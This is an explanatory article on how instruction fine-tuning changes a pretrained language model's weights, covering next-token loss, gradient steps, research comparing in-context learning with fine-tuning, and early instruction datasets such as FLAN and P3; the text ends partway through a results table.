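# Instruction fine-tuning: how a second training stage changes a pretrained language model's weights

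## What a model learns from next-token pretraining

Instruction fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, is a second stage in training a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, most of it from the web. This produces a base model. Instruction fine-tuning then trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing the text. Most models that people use as assistants have gone through both stages and some later ones. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists two later stages: training on preferences between pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer.

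Instruction fine-tuning has forerunners from 2018. It reached a commercial product in January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, the default model for its customers. Pretraining and fine-tuning both change the model's weights, which are numbers stored inside it that stay fixed when the finished model is used. To understand what fine-tuning changes, we first need to know what the weights do and what they already encode after pretraining.

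### From a text to a probability for every next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or parts of words. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "wasn't" a very low one. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

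Generating text means repeatedly choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and running the model again on the longer text.

The model computes the probabilities through a long calculation with stored numbers called weights, or parameters. (Strictly, the parameters also include some additive terms called biases, but "weights" commonly covers both.) GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*), and the largest models now have many trillions.

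Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer. The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer has two main parts.

The attention part moves information from one position in the text to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, explain it with a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired". The word "it" starts out as the same vector in every sentence, and to be of any use here it has to take up something from "chicken" (or from "road", if the sentence had ended "too wide"). The steps are as follows:

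1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three stored matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that token.
2. It compares the query at "it" with the key of every token up to and including "it". The result is one score per token.
3. It converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1.
4. It adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and a fourth matrix converts the sum back into a vector of the original length.

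A layer does this many times in parallel, each time with its own query, key and value matrices. People often call the proportions in step 3 "attention weights", but the model computes them afresh for every text. The weights that training adjusts here are the numbers in the matrices.

The feed-forward part, often called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, four times as long in GPT-3. It then applies a simple function, which in the original transformer sets negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. Each part of the layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the layer adjusts the vector rather than replacing it. The dimensions Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 imply about 1.8 billion weights per layer, two thirds of them in the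 feed-forward part. The model's 96 layers contain nearly all of its 175 billion weights.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the latest position into logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax makes probabilities of them: it raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. (Step 3 above uses the same function.) Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words, for the text "So long and thanks for":

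| Next token | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability | −log of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.51 |

### The loss, and how training lowers it

The last column is what pretraining tries to make small. Suppose the training text really does go on with "all". The model gave that token a probability of 0.44, so the loss at this position is 0.81. Had the text gone on with "that", the loss would have been 2.51. A probability of 1 for the right token would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a passage with T tokens to predict, the pretraining loss is the average over all positions:

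L = (1/T) × Σ −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The vertical bar means "given". At every position, the model is given the preceding tokens from the text, even where it would have predicted different ones. No person has to label anything, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. A page of a thousand tokens therefore provides about a thousand training examples.

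Gradient descent lowers this average. Raising one weight by a tiny amount, with all the others fixed, slightly raises or lowers the loss on the current batch of text, or hardly changes it. The gradient lists these sensitivities, one per weight, and backpropagation computes them all in one backward pass through the layers. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the plain form of the method, the weights with the most effect move furthest. The program repeats this process with each new batch. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which comes to more than 90,000 updates.

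Jurafsky and Martin compare next-token pretraining to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each wrong guess. In pretraining, each correction also makes a lasting change to the model's weights.

Prompting a finished model does not change its weights. Running a model to produce output, called inference, uses the same forward calculation as training, but there is no loss and no update. A different prompt gives different intermediate vectors, and so a different output, from the same weights. Including worked examples in the prompt can still improve the output a good deal, an effect called in-context learning. Around 2020, this effect made prompting a serious alternative to further training.

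### Why a base model continues a document instead of obeying it

When the preceding tokens are a request, pretraining raises the probability of whatever tended to follow such requests in the training text. The loss does not measure whether a response is useful.

OpenAI gave an example of what this can lead to in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of an explanation, GPT-3 produced four more requests: to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT wrote, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

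Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern "if this was text on a random webpage". The same article wrongly describes GPT-3 as explaining gravity and relativity to the child, which makes the failure look milder than it was. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, describes a string of similar requests, as OpenAI's post does. One likely place for a line like the prompt on the web is a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. OpenAI did not trace the output to particular pages, so this is only a plausible reading, but it fits the output well, including the repeated "6 year old".

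Jurafsky and Martin pair the moon landing example with a second failure from early work on GPT. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Here it treated the last three words as the start of an English sentence and finished the sentence, rather than imitating the form of the request.

Both are single outputs, and OpenAI picked the moon landing to advertise a new product. They show what kind of mistake a base model makes, but not how often. The general diagnosis does not depend on them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that predicts text well will follow instructions well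 only where the helpful response is also the likely continuation.

The likely continuation of a question is often its answer, because web pages contain many lists of frequently asked questions. Given the text "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good base model will assign a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is in place, to "Darwin". The model is still continuing a document, but in this kind of document the continuation is the answer. The same method can be used to classify text. To classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", one can write "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" has the higher probability.

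A prompt can leave unclear what the user wants, even when the model could supply it. Brown and colleagues encountered this problem with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the missing word is the last one, so a language model also assigns probability to valid continuations that don't end the sentence. The test counts these as errors.

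### What pretraining does supply

A base model may be able to do a task even if it fails to do it when instructed. Predicting text well requires much more than grammar, as Jurafsky and Martin show with sentences missing their last word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about Virginia Woolf, and "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" requires knowing that all three are flowers. In their final example, "The professor said that", the missing word is "he". A model trained on many such sentences will learn to associate professors with men by the same mechanism. The loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, and some of that is prejudiced or false.

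GPT-3 was trained on a broad mix of text. About 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from pages the team gathered by following links. Two collections of books made up 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. Corpora of this size also happen to contain many examples of tasks, such as questions with their answers, sentences next to their translations, and documents next to their summaries.

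Brown and colleagues measured how much knowledge from pretraining a base model can use by testing GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with no fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt or documents to consult. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly, compared with 50.1% for T5-11B, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for question answering. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size across the eight versions of GPT-3, which the team took as a possible sign that larger models absorb more knowledge in their parameters. Some test questions may have been in the training text because a bug let overlaps through the filter, but the team's later analysis found little effect on most of its tests.

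GPT-3 did badly on two other question sets when the prompt included no worked examples, scoring 14.6% on Natural Questions and 14.4% on WebQuestions. Adding a few examples raised the WebQuestions score to 41.5%. Since those examples can hardly have taught the model the answers to other questions, much of what looked like missing knowledge must have been a mismatch in the form of the questions or the expected answers, as the team also suspected. The Natural Questions score rose less, to 29.9%, and there the gaps in knowledge were probably real, because the questions tend to ask for very fine detail from Wikipedia.

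OpenAI filtered the training text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to keep only English. About 10 megabytes of French remained, and GPT-2 could still translate between French and English to some extent. So the model's English output about the small dog crossing the road is poor evidence of how much French it had learned.

Ouyang and colleagues saw the same gap between having a skill and applying it on request. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it when simply asked, whereas GPT-3 needed more careful prompting. Since instructions about code were very rare in InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, its skill with code must have come mostly from pretraining.

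OpenAI concluded from results like these that fine-tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which OpenAI thought was too little to teach the model much that was new. This evidence is suggestive, but a small amount of training can in principle change a model a great deal if it pushes consistently in one direction, and in 2022 OpenAI did not report a direct measurement of how much of InstructGPT's ability was already in the base model.

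## 2018 to 2020: Fine-tuning on examples or putting them in the prompt

Before 2020, developers who wanted a particular skill from a pretrained language model usually trained it again for that skill alone. OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT, both from 2018, established this approach. GPT-1 had about 100 million weights and learned by predicting the next token. The larger version of BERT had about 300 million weights and learned by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides.

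To make a sentiment classifier from either model, developers added a small output layer that produced one score per label. They then used gradient descent on labelled reviews to train the pretrained weights and the new layer together. The loss was the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For each new task, they started again from the pretrained weights with another dataset, so ten tasks required ten fine-tuned models.

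This was simpler than earlier approaches, which needed a purpose-built network for each task. But it still took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, which Brown and colleagues considered its main limit. They also worried that a large model trained on a narrow dataset would learn accidental regularities in it, so that a high benchmark score would overstate the model's ability at the task.

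### Examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's weights unchanged and put the examples in the prompt. A translation prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and end with an untranslated English sentence, which makes a French translation the likely continuation.

GPT-3 was tested with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit. That was typically 10 to 100, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The table gives results on four tasks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, and DROP asks questions about a passage that often require arithmetic. The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

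| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (accuracy, %) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| DROP (F1 score) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt presented each passage as a sentence with a blank at the end, and from several such examples GPT-3 could infer that the answer should be exactly one word. With only one example, it scored lower than with none. The same few-shot format lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model by almost 20 points. On most tasks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

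The translation result looks better than it is, because the team doubted that the earlier figure of 35.0 was the best available. On DROP, GPT-3 scored far below fine-tuned systems no matter how many examples it was given.

On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. BERT-Large averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0. GPT-3 could therefore match a fine-tuned BERT-Large with a few dozen examples per task, but it was about 500 times the size and still scored well below the best fine-tuned system. On one of the eight tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, despite several attempts at rewording the prompt.

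Prompting was also sensitive to the order of the examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) kept the same examples and changed only their order. Some orders gave results near the state of the art, and others were close to random guessing. This was true for every model size they tried, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. According to *Order Matters* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had found in 2021 that order alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. The choice of examples matters too, but well-chosen examples can still give bad results in a poor order.

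Trying many orders of the prompt's examples on labelled data can find a good one, but it requires more labelled data, which prompting with a few examples is largely meant to avoid. Lu and colleagues instead had the model generate artificial test inputs, and selected orders using statistics of its predictions on them.

### One training step beside one inference call

Fine-tuning and prompting can use exactly the same examples. They differ in what the computer does with them.

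| Stage | Training step | Inference call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | A text with its target tokens | A prompt |
| Forward pass | Computes probabilities and keeps the intermediate vectors for the backward pass | Computes probabilities and keeps the attention keys and values in a cache |
| Loss | −log of each target token's probability, averaged | None, because there is no target |
| Backward pass | Computes one gradient entry per weight | None |
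| Last stage | The optimiser writes new weights | The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again |
| What is left afterwards | Changed weights | The output text |

The model computes intermediate vectors, or activations, in both cases. During inference, the cache saves the model from recomputing the keys and values of the whole prompt for every new token. Some services keep the cache for a while in case the same prompt is sent again, but this only stores activations and doesn't change the weights. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier message because the program has included that message in the new prompt.

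In its plain form, the optimiser's update is:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most language models are trained with a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients.

A minimal example has three candidate tokens whose logits are three adjustable bias weights, set to 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the training text continues with the second token, the loss is −log 0.245, or 1.41. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 for the target token, which gives (0.665, −0.755, 0.090).

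The signs are as one would expect. Raising the first or third logit would increase the loss, and raising the second would reduce it. With a learning rate of 1, the update is:

(2, 1, 0) − (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) = (1.335, 1.755, −0.090)

The new probabilities are about 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, and the loss has fallen to 0.60. A second step on the same target would raise the target's probability to 0.72, a smaller gain because the gradient shrinks as the target becomes more likely. Steps in real training are much smaller. At GPT-3's learning rate of 0.00006, one plain gradient step here would raise the target's probability by only about 0.000015.

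In a real model the logits also depend on the text, so an example of the desired answer in the prompt can change them while the biases stay at 2, 1 and 0. If the example shifts the logits by −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090, the second token again gets a probability of 0.55. Without the example in the next call, the probability returns to 0.245, whereas the trained model gives 0.55 with or without the example.

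Training also changes the model's output on texts outside the training data. These three biases contribute to the logits after every text, so one update has made the second token more likely after any text. Updates in a full model are more selective, because most weights matter more for some texts than for others. Still, the model uses the same weights for all texts, so training on one kind of text can change the output on another.

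Some systems do update their weights during use, which is called test-time training. Before answering, the system builds a small training task from the input, for example from the worked examples in the prompt. It runs some gradient steps on that task, answers with the changed weights, and usually restores the old ones before the next user's request. The term does not cover models that generate long reasoning text before answering, because their weights stay fixed.

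### Whether the forward pass contains gradient descent

In the three-token example, a temporary shift in the logits and a change in the weights gave the same output. In 2022 two groups proposed a closer connection between prompting and fine-tuning, in which the forward pass carries out something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues had deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks from pretraining, and the proposal offered an answer.

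von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked with linear regression. The prompt consists of pairs of numbers (x, y), and the task is to predict y for a new x. Consider first how ordinary training would do this. A model y = wx starts with w = 0 and takes one gradient step on half the mean squared error over N pairs. This gives w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new x is:

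(η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention layer without the softmax can compute the same sum. Each example's xᵢ is a key and its yᵢ is the value, and the new x is the query. The layer multiplies the query by each key and adds up the values weighted by those products. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), with η/N = 0.2, gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3 and predicts 12 for x = 4. Attention gives 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12 without computing w.

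This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so the team trained small attention-only transformers on randomly generated regression tasks, most with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, a trained single-layer model made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the constructed ones. Both methods got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs. The match was weaker when the team put back softmax and layer normalisation, as in a standard transformer.

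The evidence is strong for small transformers trained on regression. But gradient descent here improves w, a tiny model that exists only implicitly in the activations, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim about full language models, calling in-context learning "implicit finetuning". They too removed the softmax from attention. The examples in the prompt then contribute a sum of values vᵢ, each multiplied by the match between its key kᵢ and the query q, and one can rearrange the total like this:

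W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

The examples now look like an update to a matrix W₀. Gradient descent on a linear layer also produces an update that is a sum of products of two vectors, an error signal and an input, so the team called the example values "meta-gradients". The analogy is loose because the model computes W₀ from the rest of the prompt rather than storing it as a weight matrix, and the derivation does not identify any loss whose gradients the values would be.

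Dai and colleagues therefore ran experiments on six classification datasets, using pretrained GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned each model on the same examples in the same order, for a single pass, updating only the matrices that produce keys and values. Of the answers that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one. The two methods shifted the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with nearly zero for random shifts.

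The overlap in corrected answers is weaker evidence than it looks. On SST-2, which involves labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Prompting therefore corrected at least three quarters of the original errors, so it was bound to share many corrections with almost any other method. The 19-point gap between the two methods is harder to reconcile with the idea that they do the same thing. Part of the gap may come from the setup, because the team tried several random draws of examples and kept those that worked best in the prompt, but tuned only the learning rate for fine-tuning.

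### Objections from order, untrained models and the direction of information

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the similarity measurements on the 1.3-billion-weight model. They found that the score for attention outputs depended on Dai and colleagues having normalised the vectors before subtracting them. With this normalisation, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough, higher than either reported average.

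Then they tried models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Without the normalising step, these models scored at least as high as the pretrained model on four of the five datasets. A second measure, which compares changes in what the model attends to, gave more mixed results. The pretrained model scored 0.31 on one sentiment dataset, where the untrained model scored 0.05, but the untrained model was slightly ahead on two others. At least for the attention outputs, then, most of the similarity seems to come from the architecture rather than from anything the model learned.

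Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that a layer in a forward pass can use only what the layers below it have computed, while the gradient for its weights also depends on the layers above it, which lie between it and the loss. A single forward pass therefore has no straightforward way to apply the gradient of the whole model's loss to its early layers. The team designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction of the next token, with no information from the layers above. It resembled in-context learning more closely than ordinary gradient descent did, with average similarity rising from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. These scores are still low, and the team thought a looser correspondence might exist.

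Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that in-context learning and gradient descent cannot be the same procedure, because in-context learning is very sensitive to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the loss over all examples, so their order has no effect. This argument does not apply to methods that update after each example, as much practical training does. They tested those methods too, using LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples. With every optimiser they tried, the output probabilities varied more across orderings of the prompt than across orderings of the training examples.

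They also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed these tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Their fine-tuned models did badly overall, with 42% accuracy on the news task after training on eight examples and 69% after training on 512. Overfitting probably explains some of this, since they made 200 passes over a handful of examples, while Dai and colleagues made one. The comparison shows that these two particular procedures give different results, but other fine-tuning settings might come closer to prompting.

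Shen and colleagues raised a different objection to von Oswald and colleagues, whose transformers had trained only on regression prompts, whereas language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. The constructed weights are also much sparser than real ones. Shen and colleagues calculated that, in a model with LLaMA's dimensions, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's actual matrices are nowhere near that sparse. A transformer can implement gradient descent on a small regression model, but we can infer little from this about what a pretrained language model does with a prompt.

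### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Earlier work had looked for a resemblance between the effects of context and of weight changes. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved an exact equivalence, showing that a surprisingly simple change to the weights would have the same effect as the context.

The proof relies on the fact that context enters a layer through attention, just before the feed-forward part multiplies the result by a weight matrix. With single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, suppose that attention outputs 2 for some token without the context and 3 with it, and that the next weight is 4. With the context, the product is 4 × 3 = 12. Without the context, a weight of 6 would give the same product, 6 × 2 = 12. For vectors, let *a* be the attention output without the context, δ the difference that the context makes, and W the weight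 matrix. The required change is:

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying *a* by W + ΔW gives W(a + δ), which is exactly what the layer computes when the context is present. ΔW has rank 1, meaning that its rows are all multiples of the same row, so two vectors are enough to describe it. For a matrix the size of GPT-3's first feed-forward matrix, which has about 604 million entries, those two vectors would have 61,440 entries in total. ΔW also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change that gives the same product.

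However, the change differs from token to token. If attention outputs 5 for another token without the context and 6 with it, the weight has to change from 4 to 4.8, because 4.8 × 5 = 4 × 6. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all tokens, but no single set can reproduce the context's effect exactly for every token. Dherin and colleagues also stress that the model never computes ΔW. ΔW describes the forward pass, and the call doesn't change the stored matrix at any point.

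They tested the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. In this setting, the implied updates also pointed in much the same direction as the updates from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. With a single-layer model, they could average the updates for up to 100 tokens into one fixed change that also worked approximately for new tokens.

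Dherin and colleagues wrote the sequence of implied updates as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of updates can be written this way. The equivalence holds even for a transformer with random weights, so it cannot explain why pretrained models get better at a task when the prompt contains examples of it.

Two later papers extended the result to other architectures. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, covered later layers, every position in the text and layer normalisation, and tested this on small regression tasks. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to current language models. A transformer also adds the attention output directly to the output of the feed-forward part, so the context needs a second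 correction there. The original proof put this correction in a bias term, which models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama do not have. Goldwaser and colleagues found other weights that could hold it.

Goldwaser and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 and on Falcon, another open model. One prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. At each step they computed changed weights that stood in for the prompt and everything generated so far, then ran the model with no context. At high numerical precision, it produced the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. At the lower precision common in practice, Gemma matched the original on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. But they caution that being able to express a context as a weight change does not mean that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

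### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

If putting text in a prompt amounted to fine-tuning on it, a model should be able to draw the same conclusions from the text either way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used invented facts that pretraining could not have covered. In one condition they fine-tuned the model on a set of documents, and in the other they put the documents in the prompt. (For the largest datasets they put only an eighth of the documents in, because very long prompts confused the model.)

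The two methods differed most on a dataset of fictional celebrities. For some people, the documents always give the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by the film she directed. In the test, the model sees the description and chooses among four names. It was right nearly every time with the documents in the prompt but almost never after fine-tuning, when it did much worse than guessing.

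The training data contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model preferred one of those names for every description. This fits the training step described earlier, because learning to continue a name with a description does not require raising the probability of the name given the description. Training did make the names that appeared as targets more likely, even where they were wrong.

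The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller when nonsense words replaced the celebrities. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp, and it did so more reliably when the statement was in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it. The prompt's advantage was clearer on syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from the premises that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon.

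Fine-tuning did better on a richer dataset of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects with made-up names. The fine-tuned model got some reversed facts right, perhaps because the articles contained other facts that supported them. Prompting still did moderately better overall. Both methods did poorly when the articles mentioned only a category's parent and the model had to infer all the category's other properties from that.

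These results come from one model and mostly from artificial language. In preliminary tests, prompting seemed to work less well with nonsense names, so the gap could be wider with realistic text. The experiments concern facts, and fine-tuning a model to respond in a certain way may well generalise differently.

Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by adding inferences to the fine-tuning data. They gave a model the training documents in its prompt and had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from them. Fine-tuning on the larger set raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts to about the level of prompting, so the weights could store a reversed fact once some of the training text stated it in that direction. In many of the tests on the made-up categories, fine-tuning on the larger set did better than prompting.

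## 2021: Public datasets rewritten as instructions

Fine-tuning a model for one task and putting worked examples in its prompt both require examples of that task. In 2021 several research groups tried to get models to do new tasks without such examples. They fine-tuned a model once on many tasks, each described in words, and then tested whether it could do a different kind of task from the description alone. Researchers had already published hundreds of labelled datasets, so the groups could rewrite existing examples as requests instead of collecting new answers.

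### From a labelled example to an instruction

A labelled dataset stores each example as a set of fields. In entailment, a standard test of language understanding, the fields are a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Here is an invented example:

- Premise: The storm cancelled the last ferry, so Ana slept on the island.
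- Hypothesis: Ana went home by ferry that night.
- Label: contradiction

A template is a piece of text with gaps for the fields, together with a rule that turns the label into words. Different templates make different training pairs from the same example:

| Input | Target |
| --- | --- |
| The storm cancelled the last ferry, so Ana slept on the island. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Ana went home by ferry that night"? OPTIONS: Yes / No / It's impossible to say | No |
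| If "The storm cancelled the last ferry, so Ana slept on the island" is true, is it also true that "Ana went home by ferry that night"? | no |
| Write a sentence that contradicts this one: The storm cancelled the last ferry, so Ana slept on the island. | Ana went home by ferry that night. |

A program can fill in a template for every example in a dataset, so a template written in a few minutes produces thousands of pairs. Training then uses the ordinary gradient step, with the answer's tokens as targets.

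The first row follows the format of FLAN, a model that Wei, Bosma and colleagues built at Google and described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They wrote ten templates by hand for each of 62 public datasets, and a program chose one of the ten at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, as in the third row. With a reversed template for film reviews, for instance, the model receives the sentiment and has to write a review.

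Scoring a model by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" has a weakness, because the model may divide its probability among many ways of saying yes, leaving less for the word "yes" itself. Listing the permitted answers in the input addresses this by showing the model which wording to use.

Earlier models had received the same kind of example in other forms. The input for T5, a Google model from 2019, was little more than a tag naming the dataset, followed by the fields. Such a tag is useless for a dataset the model never trained on. Prompts for GPT-3 imitated documents that might have appeared in its pretraining data, and the entailment question ended with "true, false, or neither? answer:". FLAN's templates are worded like requests to a person, which base models handle badly. When Wei and colleagues told FLAN's base model to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with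 "The dog runs after the cat".

The template in the second row comes from the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, which Sanh, Webson and colleagues collected through an open call for *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Thirty-six contributors wrote 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt. The organisers also encouraged variety. For example, in one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

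Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, had started a few months before either group. They took the instructions that researchers had already written for the crowdworkers who built nine datasets, and split them into 61 tasks. They arranged each task's instructions under headings such as a definition, things to avoid, and good and bad examples, and called the collection Natural Instructions. Its successor, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 people. The definitions in the successor average 57 words, compared with about eight for a FLAN instruction.

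### Results on kinds of task left out of training

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, which has 137 billion weights and had been trained only to predict the next token. Wei and colleagues sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, summarisation and entailment. To test FLAN on entailment, they trained a copy of LaMDA-PT on all the other clusters except paraphrase detection, which they left out because it is so similar to entailment. They trained a new copy in this way for each cluster they tested.

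FLAN, with no examples in its prompt, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use whichever template did best on a small set of labelled examples, so a user's first prompt would often do worse. GPT-3's published scores probably had a similar advantage. Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 scored 63.5% on RTE, an entailment dataset. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts for it on GPT-3, the one Brown and colleagues had published scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to chance.

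The next table gives FLAN's average score over all its templates, alongside the scores of its base model and GPT-3. Translation scores are in BLEU, and the others are percentages correct. In StoryCloze, the model chooses the right ending for a short story.

| Task | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
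| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 14.1 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 71.6 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |

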